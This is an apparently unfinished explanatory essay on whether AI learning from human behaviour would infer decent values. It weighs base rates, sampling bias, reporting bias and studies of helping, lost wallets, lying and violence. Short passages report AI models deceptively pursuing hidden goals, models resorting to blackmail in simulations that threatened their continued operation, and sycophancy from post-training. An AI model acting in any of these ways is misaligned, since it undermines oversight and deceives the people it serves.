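# Would a machine that learned from human behaviour get people right? Base rates, biased samples and the inference from conduct to values

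## The argument that a machine watching people would see mostly decent conduct

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to work out what people want by learning from them, instead of relying on goals that a programmer writes down. Researchers take this approach because nobody can write the goals down completely. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a self-driving car. Anyone asked what the car should do will say that it should avoid collisions. But a car designed only to avoid collisions brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has been stuck behind cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. People constantly reveal what else they care about in what they do, write and choose, so researchers let machines learn from that.

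People lie, steal and hurt each other, and a machine that learns from people may learn to do the same. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues that systems that learn from data inherit human attributes, including bias, prejudice and deception, which no generation of humans has managed to shed. Its example is an experiment in which models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing other goals. The experiment is evidence of deception by models, but it doesn't show whether they learned it from human data.

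One reply is that the worry is based on a mistaken view of people. Most of what people do on most days is harmless or kind, so a machine that saw all of it would form a favourable and fair picture of them.

### Ordinary decency

The best-known argument that people mostly behave decently comes from the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and does not involve machines. The web page *Stephen J. Gould on Human Nature* reproduces at length the magazine column in which he made it. Gould asks his readers to picture an ordinary day in an American city, even on the New York subway. People step aside for each other, smile at a child, chat with a stranger. The worst conduct might be a parent slapping a child, or a teenager on a skateboard swerving in front of an elderly woman. Gould argues that a society in which half of all friendly overtures met with a punch would collapse at once, so many people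 are wrong in their impression that half of all encounters are stressful or aggressive.

Gould's reasoning is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It rules out a world where half of all encounters turn nasty, but not one where 5 percent do. In *The Great Asymmetry*, a 1998 essay for the journal *Science*, he put the ratio at 10,000 small kindnesses for each moment of cruelty, but he counted nothing, so the number is a figure of speech. He also drew his examples from what a passer-by can see, which on a subway platform includes shoving but mostly excludes lying.

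Mo Gawdat, formerly chief business officer of Google X (the company's laboratory for self-driving cars and other speculative projects), applied this idea to machines. In a 2022 webcast from the property-finance firm Walker & Dunlop, he argued that humanity is not the horrible species it thinks it is. He had interviewed Edith Eger, whom the Nazis sent to Auschwitz at 16 and who looked after her sisters there. He said that people who know the Second World War through Hitler will think humans are horrible, while those who know it through Eger will think they are divine. Gawdat is sure that more people are like Eger than like Hitler.

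But he doesn't think the machines see the Egers. The news they take in is about the one woman who hit her husband on the head, never the 7,000 who kissed theirs before going to sleep. People are also ruder online, behind avatars, than they are in person. A single tweet by Donald Trump draws 30,000 hateful replies, and a machine that reads them starts to conclude that "humanity sucks". He also told the journalist Hugo Rifkind, "I'm sorry to say, we suck," and described the machines as children who are observing us.

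Gawdat accepts that people are mostly decent but denies that the data show it. He wants to change the data by having people behave towards each other as good parents do in front of their children, and he thinks that one or two percent of them could put doubt in the machines' minds. It is hard to see how that would work on a machine that simply tallies what it reads. If two percent of all the posts it read turned from hostile to kind, the share of kind posts would rise by only two percentage points. The proposal needs a machine that already allows for bias in its sample and treats a few kind posts as a hint of what is missing.

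Rifkind had a different doubt. If the few thousand people who direct AI couldn't change course, as Gawdat believed, why should everybody else find it easier? Gawdat conceded that they wouldn't, but said it was the only way. He also told Thought Economics, an interview site, that humans have never agreed on ethics, apart from wanting to be happy, to make those they care about happy, and to love and be loved. If he is right, it would be hard to infer one set of values from human behaviour.

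### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a standard textbook on AI, gives human behaviour a more formal job. His book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for beneficial machines, which Quanta Magazine reports in full:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
- At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
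- What people do is the machine's ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of Russell's BBC talks, states the last principle more broadly. The summary says that machines should draw on general human behaviour and written records as well as on what some people tell them, because those people may be mistaken or bad actors. If the summary is accurate, Russell is relying on broad evidence to protect the machine from a few bad informants.

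Readers of Russell have objected that breadth doesn't help if the behaviour is bad. People lie, cheat and do worse, often because they gain from it, and the objectors say Russell promises a machine that won't turn out evil without explaining why it won't. His first principle partly answers this, because a machine that serves people's preferences need not copy the conduct it learned them from. But some preferences are nasty in themselves. Quanta Magazine raises this possibility ("What if we all are kind of bad?") and reports Russell's gut feeling that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight, which is not much of an explanation. Somebody would also have to decide which preferences count as harmful, and it's difficult to see how they could do so from behaviour alone.

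Russell worries more about two other problems. People act so irrationally that their underlying preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change, sometimes within minutes and with a person's mood.

How much the objection matters depends partly on how common the lying and cheating are, which neither side estimates. Gould's point about ordinary days is relevant to that question.

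### Five premises

Gould's claim about people and Russell's claim about learning from them combine into an argument that neither man makes. What follows is a reconstruction of it:

1. Most conduct is decent.
2. The data that a machine learns from resemble that conduct.
3. The learner gets the frequencies in its data right.
4. What people do frequently shows what they value.
5. A system with the right picture of people acts well.

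Each of these can fail while the other four hold. In a town under militia rule, for example, most dealings between strangers might involve a threat or a bribe. If cameras record everything and the machine counts correctly, its picture of the town will be accurate but ugly, because decency is uncommon there. In Gawdat's example of the 7,000 kisses, people are decent but the data don't resemble them.

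A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. Gould's readers have excellent evidence about human encounters from their own lives, yet many believe that half of those encounters are unpleasant. Gould thinks they confuse effect with frequency, so one frightening incident outweighs a thousand forgettable ones. A machine with a perfect record of human life could make the same error if its training gave extra weight to striking events.

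Gawdat criticises Instagram with a story in which the step from conduct to values fails. He uses the app to find cat videos for his daughter. When it showed him a girl playing the guitar solo from "Hotel California", he pressed like. It then showed him three men playing rock music, and he swiped them all away because he disliked two of the songs and the third man played badly. By the next morning, his whole feed was young girls playing music. If his account is accurate, the recommendation engine had a correct record of what he did but inferred the wrong reason for it.

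Knowing that most people are decent would not by itself make a machine act well. A con artist knows that most people are honest and trusting, and he makes his living by exploiting that trust.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, describe a less obvious way for an accurate picture of people to lead to bad conduct. They accept much of the optimistic view. They write that training text is "saturated with pro-social behavior", because most routine dealings between people take place in stable conditions where cooperation is advantageous, and that language models default to being helpful as a result. But the same text also records the ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps that people impose when they have leverage over someone with no way out. A model that learned both patterns would cooperate in ordinary conditions but might resort to blackmail when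 a scenario threatened its continued operation. This is how they interpret Anthropic's experiments, in which many leading models did use blackmail in simulations of that kind. Their interpretation of other people's results may be wrong, but it exposes a weakness in the argument. The claim that people mostly cooperate is about all situations taken together, and the situations in which a powerful machine could do the most damage are unlikely to be ordinary ones.

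In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a narrower version of the last premise. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and they reject all six. Their claim is narrower because a system that doesn't threaten extinction could still treat people badly.

### What it means for conduct to be common

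"Most conduct is decent" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. It needs a number, and the number needs a denominator.

A *base rate* is how often something occurs in a stated population, per stated unit. Gould supposes that the most threatening thing most people encounter is a raised middle finger about once a week, which is a base rate of one per person per week. He compares this with the standards of ethologists, scientists who study animal behaviour, who call a species relatively peaceful if they see only one or two aggressive encounters in tens of hours of watching. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day encounters the gesture about once in 112 hours, so people do well by that standard.

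The *unit of count* is what the denominator of a base rate counts, such as encounters or people, and changing it can make the same conduct look rare or common. Suppose that everyone has twenty encounters a day, or 140 a week, and receives a rude gesture in one of those 140. Fewer than 1 percent of encounters then involve a rude gesture, but 100 percent of people receive one every week.

The result also depends on whose acts are counted. John Lienhard tried Gould's exercise one morning for *On Violence and Change*, an episode of a University of Houston series about technology and the people behind it. By noon he had seven pleasant encounters to report and no unpleasant ones. A dental technician had swapped baby pictures with him, two students had held doors while he carried an armload of books, and a colleague in another state had replied graciously to his testy email. Lienhard counted what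 other people did to him. A count of everyone's acts that morning would also include his email, which was less than gracious.

Lienhard's morning is a *sample*, the part of the world that somebody looked at. The *population* is everything the conclusion is supposed to cover, which for him is human beings in general. One man's morning, much of it spent at the university where he works, is a small and probably flattering sample of that population. Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a system's predictions can often be inaccurate when its training data do not represent the population under study.

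When some cases are more likely than others to get into a sample, the sample is misleading in a way that making it larger doesn't correct. This is a *selection effect*. Gawdat said that if he had known no better, his Instagram feed would have made him believe that teenage girls dominate rock music. His example of married couples shows why a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose there are 7,000 goodnight kisses for every blow to a husband's head, and that every blow makes the news but only one kiss in 7,000 does. A reader of the news then sees one blow for every kiss. Someone who reads ten times as much news sees ten blows and ten kisses, and becomes surer of the wrong ratio.

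The last distinction is between typical and average conduct. *Typical conduct* is what most people do in most situations of a given kind. The average here covers all acts, each weighted by its effects. Gould imagines a school that has spent years teaching its pupils to respect one another, until one racially motivated beating undoes the work. The typical act at that school is friendly. But if each friendly act scores +1 and the beating scores −10,000, ten thousand friendly acts and one beating add up to zero, so the average is zero even though nearly every act did some good. Gould seems to accept something like this sum, since he calls the rare moment of cruelty "sadly balancing". The argument about machines starts from typical conduct, but estimating how much harm could come of learning the rare conduct requires the weighted average as well.

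### Three kinds of learner

"A machine that learned from human behaviour" could mean three quite different machines, and the premises are not equally strained for each.

A machine that watches people through a camera sees their conduct directly. A camera over a shop door, for example, would film hundreds of customers paying and leaving for each one who slips something into a coat. Humanoid robots learn from similar material. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) explains that their models must train on video of people acting in the physical world, such as YouTube clips, as well as on text. YouTube is less representative than the shop camera because people choose what to upload. Gawdat recalls that when Google engineers set computers to watch YouTube without telling them what to look for, one of the first patterns the computers found was the cat. *Humanoid Factors* also advises developers to filter out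 abusive language and demonstrations of unsafe behaviour before training, which would make people appear better behaved than they are.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI agent placed among people rather than one that only watches them. In the model, the agent's experience there shapes how it settles conflicts between its objectives, and its copies inherit the result. The paper studies the conditions under which this result lasts and reflects the tradeoffs humans make.

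A *text predictor* learns to continue human writing, as a language model does in pretraining, its first and longest stage of learning. It is like someone who has never visited a town but has read fifty years of its newspapers, court files and letters. That reader would know a great deal about the town but might never have read about the neighbour who returned a borrowed ladder, because nobody wrote it down. For a text predictor, the argument's weakest premise is that the data resemble conduct, because an act reaches the machine only if somebody thought it worth writing about.

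A *preference learner* tries to work out what people want from what they choose. Russell's technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is, and the machine searches for actions that score well. The inverse method starts from a person's actions and searches for the reward function that would explain them. In Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a two-armed robot watched a human set a table. After seeing a fork placed to the left of a plate, the robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. A few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity. They would not be enough for most human conduct, and the premise in doubt is that what people do reveals what they value.

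Today's chatbots are first trained to predict text, and developers then turn them into preference learners of a limited sort. In this second stage, called post-training, human annotators rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", and one known result is sycophancy, in which the model panders to its user. The annotators' ratings are human behaviour too, but they are judgements of text, and it would be hard to tell from them how an annotator treats a neighbour.

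## How often people help, harm, lie and cheat

Gould guessed at the ratio of kindness to cruelty. Researchers have since counted, and their counts are the best evidence for the first premise, that most conduct is decent. The results vary a good deal depending on what each researcher counted and what they divided by.

### Small favours among people who know each other

*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) examines kindnesses of about the size Gould had in mind, such as passing someone a knife in the kitchen. It uses video of home and village life among speakers of eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa (spoken in Ecuador), Siwu (Ghana) and Murrinhpatha (northern Australia). Nobody was given a task, and the researchers mostly stayed away while the camera ran. The sample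 covers 112 gatherings, 363 people and a little over 41 hours.

The team looked for moments when one adult signalled a need for immediate help and another could respond. The signal might be a spoken request or a visible struggle, such as trying to reach a light switch. They found 1,100 such moments and sorted the responses into helping, declining and ignoring.

On average, somebody signalled a need for help once every 2 minutes and 17 seconds. That is the mean of the rates for eight languages, which ranged from once every 74 seconds among Siwu speakers to once every 4 minutes and 24 seconds among Cha'palaa speakers. The rate varied more with what people were doing than with where they lived. People signalled a need for help every 1.7 minutes when cooking or doing housework and every 7.7 minutes when only chatting.

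The responder helped in 752 cases, declined in 90 and ignored the signal in 108. The University of Sydney's press release, *Study shows humans around the world like to help* (2023), gives average rates of 79 percent granted, 10 percent declined and 11 percent ignored, all within a percentage point of the rates calculated from the raw counts.

The release also says that people grant small requests "seven times more often" than they decline them, but the counts are 752 granted and 90 declined, a ratio of 8.4. The paper gives the same figure, and adds that people helped six times more often than they ignored a request and nearly three times more often than they declined or ignored one. It doesn't show the arithmetic, but all three figures are correct if "seven times more" means the original amount plus seven times that amount. The plain ratios are 8.4, 7.0 and 3.8, and subtracting one from each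 gives 7.4, 6.0 and 2.8. A reader who takes the phrase to mean seven favours for every refusal will therefore slightly underestimate how often people help.

These totals leave out about 150 of the 1,100 moments, in some cases because the responder passed the job to somebody else or offered information instead. If every missing case had been a refusal, people would still have helped 68 percent of the time. In a test on a subset of the English clips, the coders agreed on how the person had responded only 66 percent of the time. The team then re-coded all the responses under a narrower instruction.

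People gave a reason 74 percent of the time when they declined, but only 4 percent when they helped. Rossi and colleagues infer that people everywhere expect help with small things and feel they have to explain a refusal. Murrinhpatha speakers were the main exception in how often people ignored signals. They ignored about a quarter, but openly declined no more often than anyone else. Joe Blythe, who recorded them for the team, speculates that ignoring signals helps them cope with relatives and neighbours who keep asking for goods and services.

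These findings support Gould, but the favours took almost no effort and the people who wanted them were family, friends and neighbours. The team did not study strangers, workplaces or large requests such as a loan. They found no difference between relatives and other familiar people, which suggests that family feeling doesn't explain the result. But people will meet even an unrelated neighbour again, and may need that neighbour's help.

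People also choose what to ask for. Someone whose brother-in-law has twice refused to lend his car will stop asking, so a camera in the kitchen will never record a third refusal. The 79 percent success rate therefore covers only the requests that people bother to make.

### Strangers in a fight

Stepping into a stranger's fight can be risky. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, for instance by making pacifying gestures, standing between the two parties, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities.

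In 1964 a man raped and murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the press reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later research has questioned that account, but the report prompted many experiments on the "bystander effect", in which a person is less likely to help when other people are present. Introductory psychology courses teach this effect. Philpot and colleagues don't dispute it, but they studied a different question, which is whether the victim gets help from anybody at all.

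Both findings can be true because one is a share of conflicts and the other is a share of bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of conflicts. But an average conflict had about 16.3 bystanders, of whom about 3.8, or 23 percent, intervened. The rest did nothing that the coders could count as help. The footage supports the claim that "most conduct is decent" if that means a victim in the street usually gets help, but counts against it if it means that most people who see a fight try to stop it.

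I would not be fair to call the other three-quarters indecent, however.

 

Once four people have stepped in, a fifth may only get in the way. The videos also had no sound, so a bystander who shouted "calm down" or warned that she was calling the police did not count as intervening. Each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 percent, so a victim was more likely to get help in a larger crowd, even if each person there was less likely to step in.

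Earlier researchers found very different rates of bystander intervention. Philpot and colleagues list two studies of police case files, with rates of 10.8 and 73.8 percent, and observations in bars, with rates between 26 and 40 percent. They suspect that police files and observers in noisy bars miss much of what bystanders do. This is plausible, since police reports rarely mention a hand on someone's shoulder. Definitions of intervention also differ, and Philpot and colleagues admit that theirs might look too broad. To check one such concern, they searched 85 of the clips for cases where the only help was consolation, and found one.

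The footage is also limited to nightlife and business districts, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking, and leaves out the townships around Cape Town, where public crime is more common. Stepping in may also be less brave than it looks. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of this research, reports that interveners run a low risk of becoming victims themselves, and therefore treats encouraging people to intervene as a smaller problem than helping them do it well. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that a high rate of intervention doesn't show which interventions succeed.

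And every clip begins with a conflict. The sample can show how people respond to fights, but not how often fights happen.

### Lost wallets

Honesty is easier to test than courage, because a researcher can stage a temptation. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, said he had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards that gave the supposed owner's email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The team waited up to 100 days for someone to email the owner.

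Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees there were more honest when they could have kept more money, reporting 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain why employees reported wallets more often when they held more money. Security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to the pattern. The team collected some of the reported wallets and found more than 98 percent of the money still inside, so employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, because employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet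 that held a key, which is useless to anyone else. The team attributes the effect of the money to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

This result is more encouraging about people's motives than about how often they try to return a wallet. Four in ten employees who received an empty wallet wrote to its owner, compared with just over half of those who received one with money. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 percent in the lowest country to 76 percent in the highest, so whether most people try to return a wallet depends on where they live. Some of the employees who never wrote may have been keeping the wallet for the owner to collect rather than stealing it, so anyone making a claim about what most people do has to decide how to count them.

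The team also asked 299 people to predict the American results. On average they expected employees to report 73 percent of empty wallets, 65 percent of those with $13.45 and 55 percent of those with $94.15, but reporting actually rose with the amount of money. A sample of 279 academic economists did somewhat better, predicting 69, 69 and 66 percent. If the American rates are close to the three-country averages, the public was too optimistic about the empty wallets, slightly too optimistic about the $13.45 wallets and too pessimistic about the $94.15 wallets.

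*Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the 2025 World Happiness Report, draws the simpler lesson that people are "too pessimistic about the kindness of their communities". According to SDSN's press release, *World Happiness Report 2025* (2025), wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the expectations come from a 2019 poll about the chance that a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer would return a lost wallet, while the returns come from experiments. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the finder was an employee behind a counter, with a computer, a manager and perhaps a lost-property box. I expect a passer-by alone with the same wallet would behave differently, though it isn't obvious whether they would return it more or less often.

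### Lies, and what people admit to

A lie usually looks like any other sentence, so cameras are not much help in measuring how often people lie. Researchers can either use statistics to detect lying across a group or ask people about their own conduct.

Hugh-Jones, in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*, measured lying statistically. Members of an online panel flipped a coin and reported the result, with a reward for heads. Nobody could check a single flip, but a fair coin lands heads about half the time, so a large group that reports many more heads than that must contain liars. If 70 percent of a group report heads, about 50 percent really got heads and the other 20 percent got tails and lied, which is two in five of those who got tails. In general, if *h* is the share of a group that reports heads and nobody who got heads reports tails, the share of people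 with tails who lied is 2*h* − 1.

Hugh-Jones also ran a quiz on which people could cheat, and he found large differences between countries. Such experiments measure lies told to a researcher for money, which may bear little relation to lies like telling a friend that you like her haircut when you don't. Bollich et al. (2015) raise this objection to laboratory studies of morality in general, because people may not behave in them as they do in everyday life.

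For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them at random moments between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., five times a day for three days. At each signal, participants reported any moral or immoral act from the previous hour that they had done, suffered or benefited from, seen or heard about. This method, called experience sampling, has the advantage that people remember an hour much better than a year. Hofmann and colleagues describe moral experiences as "surprisingly frequent".

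The frequency depends on which of those reports a reader counts. Only reports of acts that participants committed measure their own conduct. A robbery that a thousand participants had learned about could have entered the data a thousand times. Participants also decided for themselves what was moral, and few would think to report passing the salt, so the method misses most of the favours that Rossi and colleagues filmed. It probably also misses some of the worst conduct, because a man who hit his wife has good reason not to report it. Bollich et al. call self-reports "an inadequate substitute for measuring actual moral behavior".

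The best-known survey of lying has the same weakness. Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, and published the results in 2010. The average was 1.65, but 60 percent of respondents said they had told none, and about 5 percent of respondents reported nearly half of all the lies, or about sixteen each.

"The average person lies once or twice a day" is arithmetically correct but describes only a minority of people. Most respondents reported no lies that day, and a few reported a great many. A survey of a single day can't show whether those few always lie that much or lied unusually often that day, so Serota and Levine later used daily records kept over three months, and found some of both. Both studies rely on people to report their own lies truthfully.

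### The town with 200 assaults

Serious violence is much rarer than lying, and its measured rate depends even more on what is counted. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults has 200 assaults a year, each with a different victim. If each adult has 20 interactions a day, the town has 200,000 interactions a day, or 73 million a year.

| Unit of count | How common assault looks |
|---|---|
| Per interaction | 1 in 365,000 |
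| Per day, for the whole town | about 1 every two days |
| Per resident, per year | 1 in 50 |
| Per resident, over 50 years | about 64 in 100 |

The last line assumes that everyone runs the same risk of assault every year, regardless of what happened before. A resident then has a 98 percent chance of avoiding assault in any one year, and about a 36 percent chance of avoiding it for fifty years in a row (0.98 to the fiftieth power). The other 64 percent of residents are assaulted at least once.

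Every line describes the same town. It is true both that violence almost never happens there and that it happens to most people sooner or later. Gould's argument about the subway uses the first kind of number, but someone deciding whether to walk home alone needs something closer to the third.

The risk of homicide is tiny in any one interaction but adds up over a lifetime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate for 2021 at about 5.8 per 100,000 people. If everyone has 20 interactions a day, that is one killing in about 126 million interactions. At the same rate, about one person in 250 would die by homicide over a life of seventy years.

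People usually don't face equal risk of assault. Suppose the town's 200 assaults a year all happen to the same forty people, five times each, because they live with violent partners. The rate per interaction is still 1 in 365,000, but 99.6 percent of residents are never assaulted, while the forty are each assaulted about 250 times over fifty years. Twenty assailants could be responsible for all of it, which would mean 99.8 percent of the town has assaulted nobody. A defender of the first premise can fairly cite that last figure as evidence that nearly everyone is peaceful, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the forty.

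Violence at home is also the hardest to observe. Philpot's cameras were in the street, and although Rossi's were often in people's homes, the people filmed had given informed consent. A family with something to hide is less likely to agree to filming or to behave as usual on camera. Victim surveys come closer to the true rate. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 42,000 women across the EU for a survey published in 2014. One in three had experienced physical or sexual violence since the age of 15. Among those who had ever had a partner, 22 percent had experienced it from a partner.

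These are lifetime figures, so they belong with the bottom line of the table. Most of the interactions in those relationships were almost certainly not violent. A man who beats his wife twice a year might be civil to her on the other 363 days, and a count of their interactions would then make him look like a considerate husband.

### Frequency and severity

That husband is a problem for any count that treats all acts alike. The first premise is only about *frequency*, which is how often something happens, and not about *severity*, which is how much harm or good it does each time.

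Whether help outweighs harm in the town depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose one interaction in ten includes a small favour that saves somebody ten seconds. In a year, the residents do 7.3 million favours and save each other about 845 days. If each victim of the 200 assaults loses one day, the total loss is 200 days, about a quarter of the time saved. If each victim instead suffers a month of pain and fear, the total is 6,000 days, about seven times the time saved, even though the number of assaults is the same.

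Time is a crude measure of suffering, and favours do more than save time. Rossi and colleagues argue that small acts of help accumulate into reputations and relationships, and a town without them would be miserable. Somebody who gave that more weight could reverse the result again. Counting can't settle the comparison, because the answer depends on weights that don't come from the data.

Dishonesty can also be infrequent but costly. Cohn and colleagues cite estimates that tax evasion costs the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that corruption and other illicit financial flows cost developing countries up to $1.3 trillion. A person who cheats on an annual tax return commits one dishonest act in a year of 7,300 interactions, and may well return a lost wallet.

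War is the hardest case to count, because it depends on cooperation. On a six-hour flight, the members of a bomber crew might pass each other charts, read out checklists, share coffee and answer every request promptly, and near the end one of them might press a button that kills 200 people. By the method used for kitchens and villages, the flight would contain hundreds of granted requests, including the order to release the bombs, and perhaps no refusals.

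The homicide rate doesn't include deaths in war, because the UN's definition of intentional homicide excludes them. Deaths per person per year would be a better measure, but it has to be calculated over a long period. A country can have almost no war deaths for forty years and then lose one percent of its people in the following year, so a rate based only on the quiet years would badly understate the danger.

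## What gets recorded and what does not

The researchers who filmed kitchens and handed in wallets chose their cases in advance and recorded every result, including the dull ones. A language model's training text instead consists of what people happened to write, for their own reasons. The second premise of the argument is that this text resembles what people do.

### From the street to the training set

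Suppose that on the same evening a woman jump-starts her neighbour's car and a man robs a petrol station. A model can learn of either act only if somebody notices it, thinks it worth telling and writes it down. Somebody must then publish the account where a crawler, a program that collects web pages, can find it. Other people may copy it. The account must also pass the filters that developers use to clean their training data.

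Suppose a man does his neighbour a favour, and someone else in the town commits a robbery. The neighbour mentions the favour to his wife, who tells nobody else. The local paper publishes one article when the robbery happens, another when the police make an arrest and a third after the trial, and a news site in the next county reprints the first. A web crawler would find four pages about the robbery and none about the favour, although each happened once.

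The *recording rate* of an act is the probability that an act of that kind leaves a trace in the data a system learns from. It is close to zero for a favour and close to one for a robbery. It doesn't measure how many times that trace is copied, which can be very many. Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large and widely used collection of web text. Developers can remove identical passages like that one, but three differently worded articles about one robbery will probably remain.

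### Murders and hugs

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The founding demonstration is *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), by Gordon and Van Durme, who worked on programs that learn general facts by reading. Builders of such programs tended to assume that the more often a claim appeared, the likelier it was to be true. To show the problem with this assumption, Gordon and Van Durme looked up some everyday verbs in Google's word counts from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006.

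| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

People wrote "murdered" almost five times as often as "hugged" and about seven times as often as "blinked". Yet if everyone gave just one hug a month, there would still be about 200,000 hugs for every homicide worldwide.

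These are counts of words, which are only a loose guide to how often people do things. "Murdered" turns up in history books and song lyrics, and thousands of pages may concern the same victim. "Laughed" appears more often than "murdered", so some pleasant acts do get written about. Gordon and Van Durme also report a second count from Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. In that count the order partly reverses. Knext extracted 41,215 instances of the claim that a person may breathe and only 16,890 of the claim that a person may murder somebody. The researchers attribute this partly to Knext's rules, which discard any mention of murder without a stated victim. The exact ratios therefore depend on the method, but neither method comes close to the real proportions.

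The problem extends beyond violence. Knext found nearly a million references to people having eyes, but only 1,568 to people having spleens. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits. First, people give each other as much information as the conversation needs and no more, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in his *maxim of quantity*. Nobody mentions "a man with two legs", since the listener already assumes he has two. Second, people talk about what interests them. A report on a Californian forest fire will say how many homes were destroyed and how many people were killed, but probably not how many chipmunks died.

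Under Grice's maxim, ordinary decency is especially likely to go unrecorded, because people expect it. A diary entry that read "the cashier gave me the right change" would make a reader wonder whether that cashier often gave the wrong change. In an old story, a ship's mate is annoyed that the captain has written "The mate was drunk today" in the log. When the mate keeps the log the next day, he truthfully writes "The captain was sober today", which a reader would take to mean that the captain was usually drunk.

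### What people take for granted

Text can reveal conduct that nobody states, because writers assume it. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I forgot the money to buy groceries". The sentence is about forgetting, but it would make no sense unless people paid for groceries. Linguists call this kind of background assumption a *presupposition*. Similarly, someone who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and someone who mentions that a tree had no branches implies that most trees have them.

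A complaint can be evidence that people usually behave decently. People who write "she didn't even say thank you" expect others to say it. A local paper would probably not report that a driver had fled the scene of an accident if all drivers did so. A reader who understood this could learn a lot about how people ordinarily behave from a newspaper full of crime. Experiments can test whether language models do the same.

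But presuppositions reveal expectations, which can differ from actual rates. The complaint about the missing thank-you makes sense if 95 percent of people say thank you, but also if 60 percent do and the writer thinks everybody should. Presuppositions also retain some of the bias, since Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". They suggest that video, which records people blinking whether or not anyone finds it interesting, could supply part of what is missing.

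### What the papers print

The bias towards unusual events is strongest in the news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000.

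Those two ratios are too high. Acisu (2025), a methods note with the same title, lists "assault", "shooting" and "domestic violence" among the search terms for homicide, and many victims of those survive. The terrorism articles include coverage of conflicts abroad, while the 16 deaths are American only. Correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse the result, and a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar proportions. The comparison has a more serious limitation for the present question, because heart disease isn't something people do to each other. It shows how much newspapers favour dramatic events over routine ones, but we can only infer that they treat kindness as they treat heart disease.

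Readers encourage this preference. Upworthy, a website famous for its clickable headlines, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story to find out which drew the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed more than 12,000 of these trials. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

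The effect is small. On average 1.39 percent of people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would bring that to about 1.42 percent. The finding also covers only the wording of headlines for stories the editors had already chosen, and the choice of stories may matter more. Despite the incentive, Upworthy's writers used slightly more positive words (2.83 percent of the total) than negative ones (2.62 percent). However, the second most common "positive" word was "pretty", which isn't positive in a phrase like "pretty awful".

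### Who does the writing

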